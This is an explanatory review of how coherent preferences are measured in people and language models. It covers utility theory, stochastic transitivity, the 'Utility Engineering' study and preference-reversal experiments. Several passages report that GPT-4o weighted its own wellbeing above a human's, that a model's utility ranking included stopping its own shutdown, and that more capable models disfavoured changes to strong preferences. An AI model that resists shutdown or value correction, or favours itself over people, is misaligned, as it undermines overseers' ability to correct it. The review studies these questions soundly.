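# How coherent are preferences? Measurements in people, animals and language models

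## What coherent preferences are and how they are measured

A preference is a comparison between options, such as preferring tea to coffee, or a job near home to a better-paid one in another city. A set of preferences is coherent when one ranking, or one numerical scale, can describe them all. Economists have relied on this idea since the early twentieth century, and psychologists have tested it on people and animals for decades. AI researchers now run the same kinds of test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

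The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, and describes a long dispute over whether preferences are states of mind that cause choices or only patterns in the choices. Researchers can mostly measure preferences without settling this dispute. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model's preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether the model feels anything.

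Economists care about coherence because they use utility theory to explain and predict choices, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. They also care because welfare economics often judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is hard to do if those preferences don't form a ranking. Coherence matters to choosers too, because incoherent preferences can lose them money. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who pays ten cents for each swap she likes, can make three swaps and end up with the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer.

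### From comparisons to numbers

Measuring coherence starts with a preference relation, which specifies the option a chooser prefers in each pair, or that it is indifferent. A preference for $A$ over $B$ is usually written $A \succ B$, and indifference between them is written $A \sim B$.

A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, which are pairs where the chooser neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. The relation is transitive if a chooser who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. The stamp collector violates transitivity with a preference cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

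Ordinary habits of comparison can produce cycles, even when there is a good reason for each preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is nicer and the other colours look equally good to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of its blue ball.

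A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive, a standard result that Dean (2015) reviews in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. Preferences that follow a utility function must be complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Conversely, if preferences are complete and transitive, each option can be scored by counting the options it is at least as good as, and transitivity guarantees that a preferred option scores higher. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as 1,000, 2 and 1, so the larger number is not evidence that the top option is much better than the rest.

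Economists measure how much better one outcome is than another by asking about gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, and an expected utility maximizer always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. Suppose such a person prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, prefers Oslo to staying at home, and is indifferent between Oslo for certain and a gamble that gives her Rome with probability 0.7 and home with probability 0.3. If Rome has utility 1 and home has utility 0, Oslo must have utility 0.7. We can then meaningfully say that going from home to Oslo adds more than twice as much utility as going from Oslo to Rome.

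According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, if preferences over gambles satisfy a suitable set of axioms, the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. This means that only its zero point and the size of its unit can change, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. This result requires an assumption beyond a consistent ranking of sure outcomes, because a chooser can rank all of them without a cycle and still value gambles by some rule other than their average utility.

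### Why tests use probabilities

People sometimes answer differently when asked the same question twice. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober distinguish two possible explanations: variability, where a person wants different things at different times, and preferences that contradict the axioms of rational choice. Someone who picks coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday has shown variability but not, so far, a violation of the axioms. One answer per pair of options gives little basis for telling the two apart, so experimenters repeat the question and work with choice probabilities, meaning how often a person chooses A over B.

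Researchers disagree about where the variation comes from. Some think the chooser has a stable utility for each option but judges it with some error, so choices between options of similar utility can change from day to day. Others think people often have no settled ranking and build a preference when the question arises, from whatever its wording and setting bring to mind. One chooser may also hold several orderings and use different ones at different times. A further complication, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses, is that some pairs are hard to compare. A buyer has little trouble choosing between two laptops that differ only in colour, but she may waver between two that differ in operating system, speed and storage, even if one of them would suit her much better.

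### Random utility models

In a random utility model, each option's utility is a stable value plus a random error that varies from one choice to the next, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total.

In a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, each option's utility comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

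$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Take means of 1 and 0 and variances of 1 each. The fraction is $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, and $x$ wins about 76% of the time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted this model to the answers of language models, with a separate mean and variance for every outcome.

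In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference of their scores $\theta$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{e^{\theta_x} + e^{\theta_y}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_x - \theta_y)}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so $x$ has a 73% chance of winning whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 11 and 10. Wang and colleagues report their results on the Elo scale used in chess, which is the same model in different units. A 600-point lead on that scale corresponds to winning 97% of the time.

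In practice, the researcher starts with the observed choices, finds the scores that make them most likely, and checks how well those scores predict comparisons left out of the fit. Good predictions are evidence that a single scale accounts for most of the choices. Poor predictions are harder to interpret, because the chooser may be incoherent or the assumed curve may have the wrong shape.

### Transitivity when answers vary

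Ordinary transitivity describes fixed preferences, so choice probabilities need their own version. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same conditions, that the rate at which A beats C be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. The rationale for the strong condition is that A and C lie further apart on the scale than either does from B, so the choice between them should be the easiest of the three.

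Si illustrates the difference with data from John Clithero's snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity holds because 61% is more than half. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because participants would have had to choose KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time.

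These figures pool many people, and pooling alone can produce the failure. Si describes a population in which 58% rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third, while the rest each hold one of three other rankings. This population would produce exactly these percentages even if no one's ranking ever changed. Something similar can happen with one person whose ranking varies. Suppose she ranks the options ABC on a third of occasions, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Even weak stochastic transitivity fails, although her ranking was transitive on every occasion. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of treating such a failure as proof of intransitive preferences.

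The Bradley–Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity, and so does a Thurstonian model with equal variances. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats both as special cases of a broader strongly transitive class. A Thurstonian model with unequal variances can violate strong transitivity. Suppose A has mean 1.1 and variance 8.5, B has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and C has mean 0 and variance 0.5. A beats B 51% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, so strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 84% of the time. A beats C only 64% of the time, because A's utility varies so much between draws. The model still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, since the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. It also satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which (ties aside) requires A to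 beat C at a higher rate than the smaller of the other two; *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists models with normal noise among those that meet this condition.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity does not by itself refute the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, because that model allows a separate variance for each option and so need not satisfy the condition. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) says that all random utility models satisfy it, but the paper defines these as models in which the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option.

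### Counting cycles

A cruder test is to ask about each pair once and count the cycles. Three options make three pairs, and three either-or answers can come out in $2^3 = 8$ ways. Six of these each match one of the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A chooser that flips a coin for every answer produces a cycle in 2 of 8 cases, or 25%. Any reported cycle rate should be compared with that figure. A rate of 20% is close to what coin flips would give, though it may sound low.

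A coherent chooser whose answers are noisy can still produce some cycles. Someone who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three options, will produce a cycle about 13% of the time if asked about each pair once. A low cycle rate can therefore reflect well-ordered preferences, strong preferences, or both.

The number of cycles becomes an erratic measure as lists get longer. Regenwetter and colleagues compare two sets of preferences over the numbers 0 to 101, each of which ranks the numbers from high to low except for one reversed pair. There is one cycle if the reversal is that 0 beats 2, but there are 100 if 0 beats 101. Random answers are also much less likely to form a complete ranking of a longer list than to avoid a cycle among three options. With five options, only 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers are rankings.

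### Four ways of asking

In a forced choice, the chooser sees two options and must answer A or B. This method is quick and easy to score, but the chooser cannot report indifference or a preferential gap, so the answers appear to satisfy completeness even if the chooser's preferences do not.

In a pricing task, the chooser prices each option separately, for example by stating the lowest amount she would sell it for. The experimenter can then compare the ranking implied by these prices with her direct choices.

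In a budget task, the chooser repeatedly divides money among several goods at different prices. If she buys one bundle when another was cheaper, she reveals that she prefers the one she bought, provided she would always like a little more of something. Her choices satisfy a condition called GARP if all these revealed preferences are consistent with one another, and an index called the CCEI measures how close they come.

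Finally, the experimenter can give the choice consequences for the chooser. Wang and colleagues had 20 language models name one of two tasks on the first line of their response and then carry it out. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as putting words in alphabetical order.

A stated preference is what a chooser says it prefers when the answer has no consequences. A revealed preference is one that researchers infer from choices whose consequences the chooser faces. The two can differ in people, who may praise one product in a survey and buy another. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences. A model that chose to receive a kayak, for example, did not get one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses "revealed preference" more broadly, to include a model's one-letter answer about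 a hypothetical investment. This is in keeping with an older habit among economists of using the term for anything they infer from choice.

In the design by Wang and colleagues, unlike in a questionnaire, a model's answer affects the work it does next. How much this matters to the model is debatable, because nobody knows whether having to alphabetize an extra forty words burdens a model in the way it would burden a person.

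### How a language model answers a forced choice

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the letters A and B have logits of 2 and 1 and every other token is negligible. The model answers A 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 100%. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model. With two possible answers, it is the Bradley–Terry model with logits divided by temperature in place of scores.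 When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can read the logits directly. With a closed model, they ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, chance also affects every token of the reasoning.

The protocol of Mazeika and colleagues is typical. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed the model two at a time, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to respond with only a letter. For most experiments they collected ten answers per prompt at temperature 1.0, then ten more with the two options swapped. Each question went to the model in a fresh context, so the model, unlike a person in a laboratory, could not use its earlier answers to stay consistent. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about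 only some of them. They used an algorithm to choose which pairs to ask about next, favouring outcomes that seemed close in utility and had so far come up in few comparisons.

Swapping the order of the options helps control for position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it is listed. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so a model that answers A both times counts as indifferent. Wang and colleagues randomize the order and add a position term to the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the bias and remove it from the scores. Chawla and colleagues present both orders under four wordings and replace the letters with random labels.

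The match between the softmax and random utility holds within each prompt, but not necessarily across prompts. The logits attach to the letters A and B in a particular prompt, and the architecture does not ensure that a model gives a kayak the same value whether the alternative is a horse or ten dollars. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the axioms of coherent choice as restrictions to test.

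## The view that language models have a stable utility function

On one reading of the evidence, a language model attaches a fairly steady value to each outcome it reads about, and its answers to preference questions are noisy reports of those values. Mazeika and colleagues argued for this view in detail in a February 2025 preprint and a revised version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year. They conclude that large models have coherent value systems and that coherence increases with capability. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, makes a stronger claim, describing models as "optimizing for internally learned values".

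If language models have a stable utility function, a model should value a kayak about the same whatever it compares the kayak with. That value should also help predict how the model treats gambles in which a kayak is a possible outcome, and what it writes when it isn't given a list of options.

### Estimating the utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, all released in 2023 or 2024, ranging from the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o. Every model compared outcomes from the same list of 500. The list mixes personal gains, chores and world events, such as becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, spending an hour on an essay about Hume, and an asteroid devastating the Earth.

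The algorithm that picked the pairs chose 8,965 for each model, about 7% of the total. It works in rounds:

1. Draw random pairs so that every outcome appears in exactly two of them, ask the model about these pairs, and fit a first set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, find those whose fitted means are close together (the closest 10%) and whose outcomes have come up in few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%).
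3. Ask about up to 500 of these, fit the utilities again, and return to step 2.

Researchers learn more from pairs whose fitted utilities are close. Once the fit has placed a free horse far above an asteroid strike, asking a model to choose between them adds almost no information. The number of pairs is $2N\log_2 N$, with $N = 500$, which is about twice the roughly $N\log_2 N$ comparisons needed to sort $N$ items when the answers contain no errors. Each model answers 20 times per pair, ten in each order, for a total of about 179,000 answers.

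The Thurstonian model has 1,000 free parameters here, a mean and a variance for each outcome. That is enough to fit some of the data whatever the answers were, so the researchers tested the utilities on random pairs that the fit had not used. They counted how often the option that the language model chose more often also had the higher fitted utility. Random pairs include many easy ones, like the horse and the asteroid, so an accuracy of 90% doesn't mean that the utilities predict 90% of the close choices correctly.

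The temperature setting made little difference. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means at different temperatures correlated above 0.99.

### How well one scale fits

The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices. The NeurIPS version adds a simulated model that answers every question by coin flip, and the same procedure predicted 50.3% of that model's choices. GPT-4o was also much more decisive. On average, 90.3% of its answers about a pair favoured the same outcome, compared with 58.7% for the simulated model. The simulated model's figure is above 50% only because twenty coin flips rarely split exactly ten and ten.

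Mazeika and colleagues treat this decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. The proxy is loose, because a chooser that is indifferent between two options satisfies completeness but may split its answers evenly.

To measure transitivity, the researchers sampled triples of outcomes and computed the probability of a preference cycle. They report a probability below 1% for the largest models, but their figure for GPT-4o, a base-10 logarithm of −1.61, is equivalent to about 2.5%. The coin-flipper's logarithm is −0.484, equivalent to 33%. That is higher than the 25% expected from a single coin flip per pair, so it is safer to compare the paper's rates with each other than with 25%. GPT-4o's cycle rate was about a thirteenth of the coin-flipper's.

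These results rule out the sceptical view that models answer such questions more or less at random. The order is also recognizable. An illustration in the paper shows, from lowest to highest, three hours of translating legal documents, a coffee mug, $5,000, stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and the discovery of a new fundamental particle.

### Tests that go beyond the ranking

A scale that fits the answers might exist only in the researchers' statistics, so Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to look for it inside the models. As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained the weights so that the sums would predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, using the same preference data as before. The model read each outcome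 alone, without an alternative to compare it with.

The predictions were close to chance in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model probed, but in Llama 3.3 70B they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The larger model's activations therefore contain something close to a ranking before the model compares any options. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because a model that formed each preference only when comparing a pair wouldn't need such a ranking. However, a probe can't show that the model uses this information when it chooses. Researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the choices change.

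The Thurstonian fit infers the gaps between utilities from how often one outcome is chosen over another. The lottery test uses gambles as a second source of information about those gaps, and the two sources may give different results.

Suppose the fit gives $100 a utility of 0.6 and $0 a utility of −0.8. A 50–50 lottery between them has an expected utility of −0.1. The researchers also have the model compare the lottery with other outcomes, and fit a utility to the lottery from those answers. If the result is 0.2, the error is 0.3. They found that the average error was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. In capable models, for instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular candidates winning.

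Another experiment tested whether models value some states as means to others. The researchers wrote 20 small Markov processes, which are systems that move from state to state with fixed probabilities. Each had two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of promotion and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, a chooser who cares about hard work only for its results should value working hard at 0.7 and not working hard at 0.2. For each process, the researchers looked for the rewards for the final states that best fit the model's utilities for all four states, and measured the remaining error.

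This error, too, was smaller in more capable models. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and no longer fell with capability. The models' utilities are therefore consistent with realistic probabilities, not with just any set.

Finally, the researchers replaced the choice between A and B with open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They had separately fitted utilities to the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Guesses would match far less often, because there were many paintings to choose from. The result links two quite different ways of asking, although both ask about imaginary situations.

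### Trends across models

The claim that coherence grows with capability is based on comparisons between models. Mazeika and colleagues plot each measure against a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 0.76 |
| Average decisiveness | 0.87 |
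| Cycle rate (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Error on lotteries with stated probabilities | −0.87 |
| Error on lotteries with unstated probabilities | −0.68 |
| Error in the Markov process test | −0.56 |
| Free-text answers that match the top-rated option | 0.87 |

All seven correlations are in the direction the view predicts. In a separate experiment on delayed payments, more capable models also discounted the future in a more human-like way. But the correlations are across about two dozen models that differ in size, training data and developer all at once, and the study didn't vary one of these while holding the others fixed. A weak model may also have trouble with the task. If it sometimes loses track of which outcome was option B, its answers will look less coherent whatever it prefers, and a stronger model will look more coherent because it reads the questions better. We can't tell from the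 trend alone whether preferences form as models grow or whether larger models are just better able to do the task.

The same doubt applies to a finding that the paper calls utility convergence. The researchers compared models' utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. More capable models had more similar utilities, even across developers. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much the utilities within each group differed. This spread has a correlation of −0.98 with MMLU. Neighbouring points in that comparison share most of their models, which smooths the trend and makes the correlation look stronger than it would with independent data. Noise may also contribute, because two noisy measurements of the same ranking resemble each other less than two clean ones.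 Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they learn from overlapping text, but they did not test this.

A stable utility function might also include an aversion to having one's values changed. To test for this, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes where a model preferred one, and described a future in which it would prefer the other. They fitted utilities to these futures along with the other outcomes. More capable models tended to rank the reversal of a strong preference lower relative to the reversal of a weak one. The correlation between MMLU scores and the paper's score for accepting such changes is −0.64. Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that present-day models resist changes to their values.

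Training can change the utilities. The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model vote as six people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the votes, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The share of its free-text answers that matched its top-rated option fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities after the change, though a model of this size did so in only about a third of cases before the training.

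### Exchange rates

Researchers can use a model's fitted utilities to calculate the exchange rate between two goods, which is how much of one has the same utility as one unit of the other. The paper's most striking results come from these exchange rates.

The method has two stages. The model first compares outcomes that involve different quantities of different goods, such as the lives of people from various countries, and the researchers fit a utility to each outcome as before. They then draw a curve for each good:

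$$U(N) = a\ln N + b.$$

Here $N$ is the quantity, $b$ is the utility of a single unit, and $a$ is how strongly utility responds to quantity. Because the curve is logarithmic, every doubling adds the same utility, so going from 1 life to 2 counts for as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Mazeika and colleagues report that such curves often fit very closely, and they left out goods whose curves did not.

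Suppose two goods have the same slope $a$. Then $N_1$ units of the first are worth as much as $N_2$ units of the second when $a\ln N_1 + b_1 = a\ln N_2 + b_2$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = \exp\left(\frac{b_2 - b_1}{a}\right).$$

If the slopes differ, there is no single rate, because the answer depends on the quantities.

By this calculation, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. In a comparison of religions, it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. It also gave its own wellbeing more weight than that of a middle-class American. The researchers point out that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. They regard these exchange rates as biases that only a large set of comparisons can expose.

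The exponential makes these rates very sensitive to small shifts in utility. If $a = 0.5$ and the intercept of one good shifts by 0.45, the exchange rate changes by a factor of $e^{0.45/0.5} = e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. A utility difference of 0.45 is modest. In a Thurstonian model where both variances are 1, it corresponds to choosing one option over the other 62% of the time. A rate of ten to one needs a difference of 1.15, which corresponds to a 79% preference.

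The slope matters just as much. With $a = 0.25$, the same shift of 0.45 changes the rate by a factor of six. A model whose answers depend little on the numbers will have a low slope, so even a slight preference for one country will produce a large ratio of lives. These values are illustrative, and GPT-4o's slopes and variances may differ. The finding that GPT-4o's answers favoured some nationalities over others is therefore better supported than the figure of ten to one.

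GPT-4o chose between descriptions of outcomes and never actually traded ten lives for one. The researchers derived that rate from curves they fitted to its choices. The NeurIPS version adds a limitations section that describes a related problem. The prompts present outcomes as observations about the world but do not specify the rest of the world's state, so each model can fill in its own background. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give little value to the news that it has been. Similarly, a model might rate news of a patient's recovery lower for a country where it assumes good treatment is standard, without valuing that patient's life any less.

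### Does a good fit mean that a model has values?

One objection is that a utility function is easy to have, since any complete and transitive preferences over a finite list have one. A program that always picks the outcome whose description comes first alphabetically would never produce a cycle and would answer the same way every time. A Thurstonian fit would predict nearly all of its held-out choices, but we wouldn't conclude that the program values anything. A sceptic can therefore accept the 92% and still question whether it is evidence of values.

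Mazeika and colleagues reply that a good fit is far from guaranteed, because random answers about hundreds of outcomes are extremely unlikely to be even approximately transitive. The coin-flipper's 50.3% supports this. They also say they use "utility" in its technical sense, as a way of representing whatever values an agent has, and that the framework can fail, since a model whose answers fitted no utility function would be evidence against coherence.

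This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fit is an artefact of the method, but it doesn't address the example of the alphabetical program, whose choices are perfectly orderly. The lottery test addresses it better. The alphabetical position of "50% chance of $100" is unrelated to the average position of its prizes, so the program would have large errors where GPT-4o's are fairly small. All of the tests together support the view much more strongly than transitivity alone does.

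A harder explanation to rule out is that the model merely rates how good an outcome sounds, much as it might rate whether a film review is positive. Such a model would score each description separately, so its answers would be transitive and a linear probe could recover the score from a single description. A lottery would sound about as good as a mixture of its prizes, and working hard for a promotion would sound better than not bothering. Asked which painting to save, the model would name the one it rated most precious, and it would probably favour the same painting in a forced choice. Models trained on similar text would also give similar scores. The model could therefore pass all of these tests, at least roughly, without having any preference about which outcomes happen.

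Mazeika and colleagues address a similar objection, that models only repeat biases in their training data. They answer that utilities have far more structure than simple biases, and that larger models increasingly use them to make decisions in free text. The structure doesn't distinguish utilities from a consistent sense of what sounds good, which would have the same structure. The free-text answers would distinguish the two if they were decisions with consequences, but the model only had to say which painting it would save in a hypothetical case.

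The high value that GPT-4o placed on its own wellbeing looks like more promising evidence for this view, because an impartial judge of outcomes would have no obvious reason to favour itself. But the experiment referred to GPT-4o as "You", a word that refers to a human reader in most of a model's training text, so GPT-4o may have rated the outcome as a person would.

Defenders of the view could also accept the description and deny that it conflicts with theirs. A model that judges every outcome by one steady standard has a utility function in the technical sense. This would be enough for many of the results above, but not for the claim that models optimize for their values, or for the introduction to the NeurIPS version, in which Mazeika and colleagues write of AI systems "genuinely possessing their own goals and values". Those claims concern what a model does when it has work to do and its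 choices affect the result. A model might rank a cure for malaria far above a tidy spreadsheet in every forced choice, and then spend all its effort on the spreadsheet because a user asked for one.

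## The view that preferences are constructed by the question

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's answers as measurements of values it had before anyone asked. Many psychologists doubt that people have such values for most of the things researchers ask about. On their view, a person who must choose between two unfamiliar gambles, or name a price for one, builds an answer on the spot, and the form of the question affects which features of the gambles she attends to. The view concerns options with different advantages, where a person has to decide how much each advantage matters. Some preferences, such as preferring $10 to $5, don't need to be constructed.

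This view conflicts with the assumption in standard models of choice that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same order of preference. For example, someone who prefers A to B should also put a higher price on A. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman call this assumption procedure invariance in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (2006, first published in 1990). The main evidence for constructed preferences is preference reversal, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

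### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with about the same expected value. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of winning a modest amount, and the other offered a lower chance of winning a larger amount. In one pair, the likely-win bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (expected value $3.95), while the large-prize bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (expected value $3.94). Participants chose a bet from each pair and later priced every bet separately.

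| Experiment | Participants | Price | Stakes | Reversals after choosing the likely-win bet | Reversals after choosing the large-prize bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

In all three experiments, reversals were more common in one direction than the other. If people were merely careless, we might expect both directions about equally often. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed every time they chose the likely-win bet. Participants also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, and their ratings were as high when they reversed as when they were consistent.

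Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the prize, because both are sums of money, and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. One participant defended his price for a bet by saying it was less than half the prize, though his chance of winning was only 7 in 36.

The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, gives more direct support. The more the large-prize bet could lose compared with the likely-win bet, the more participants chose the likely-win bet (a correlation of 0.82), but this difference had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes correlated with how many people priced the large-prize bet higher (0.55), but hardly at all with choices. If people used one set of utilities for both tasks, we would expect prizes and losses to matter in both.

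The third experiment gave participants good reasons to be careful. They played the bets on a roulette wheel for money, and made each choice and set each price three times. After a participant named a selling price, the wheel produced a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, he sold the bet for that amount; otherwise he played it. Under this rule, a participant does best by naming the amount the bet is worth to him. Someone who values a bet at 400 points but asks 550 will miss an offer of 500 he would have liked to accept.

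In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic kept, one participant chose the likely-win bet all three times. He then priced it at 400 points each time, and the large-prize bet at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could sell him the large-prize bet for 550, swap it for the likely-win bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time round without playing either bet. The experimenter explained this kind of trade to participants who were reluctant to change their answers. Of the eleven people interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trade, and two refused to change anything.

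### Attempts to make it go away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran further experiments for *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), hoping to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They thought participants might have had too little at stake to think hard, taken more risks after winning some money, or been indifferent but forced to pick a bet. They also considered that people might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott paid participants for one decision drawn at random, so that earlier winnings couldn't affect later answers, and let them say that they didn't care which bet they got.

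The reversals persisted with real incentives. Participants who chose the likely-win bet reversed about 70% of the time, compared with 56% without incentives. This doesn't show that money makes people less coherent, because the rates count only choices of the likely-win bet, and incentives can change how often people make that choice and which people make it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that reversals come from a lack of motivation. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including for bets with negative expected value.

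### Is it a preference cycle or a wrong price?

A reversal could come from intransitive preferences. Suppose someone chooses the likely-win bet over the large-prize bet, but prices the likely-win bet at $4 and the large-prize bet at $6. If both prices match what she would choose between each bet and cash, she prefers the large-prize bet to $5, $5 to the likely-win bet, and the likely-win bet to the large-prize bet, which is a cycle. Otherwise, at least one price doesn't match her choices.

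Tversky and colleagues separated the two by also offering a choice between each bet and a cash amount that lay between the prices, such as the $5 here. Every reversal then fits one of four patterns:

| Cash or large-prize bet? | Cash or likely-win bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | Cash | Preference cycle | 10% |
| Cash | Cash | Large-prize bet overpriced | 66% |
| Bet | Bet | Likely-win bet underpriced | 6% |
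| Cash | Bet | Both prices wrong | 18% |

So in nine cases out of ten, the person's choices among the two bets and the cash were transitive, but her prices were inconsistent with those choices. Theories that explain reversals by dropping transitivity can therefore account for only a small part of the effect. A test for cycles could also miss most of the inconsistency, because a person can be transitive both when choosing and when pricing even if her choices and prices disagree.

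If people overprice the large-prize bet because they are answering in money, changing the units should change the result. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports such an experiment. When participants valued lotteries in cash, they put higher values on the risky ones, although most picked the safe ones when choosing directly between them. Other participants valued the same lotteries in probabilities, by giving the chance of winning that would make another gamble equally good. They put higher values on the safe lotteries, in line with the direct choices. The same happened with delayed payments, where values in cash favoured the larger, later payment and values in time favoured the sooner one.

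### Do practice and incentives uncover a stable preference?

Plott later gave economists a way to accept these results and keep the assumption that preferences are stable. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but may need practice to find out what they are. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes the hypothesis this way: people give biased answers in unfamiliar tasks, but with enough experience and incentive they make considered choices that reflect what they really want. If so, someone's choices during an hour in a laboratory would be a poor guide to her choices in a market she uses every week.

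The evidence is mixed on whether practice and markets make preferences more consistent. According to Collins and James (2015), Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, reduced the number of reversals between choices and valuations by using repetition, feedback and markets. But in tests by Sugden and several colleagues, violations of expected utility theory often persisted after repeated practice with real incentives, sometimes in markets.

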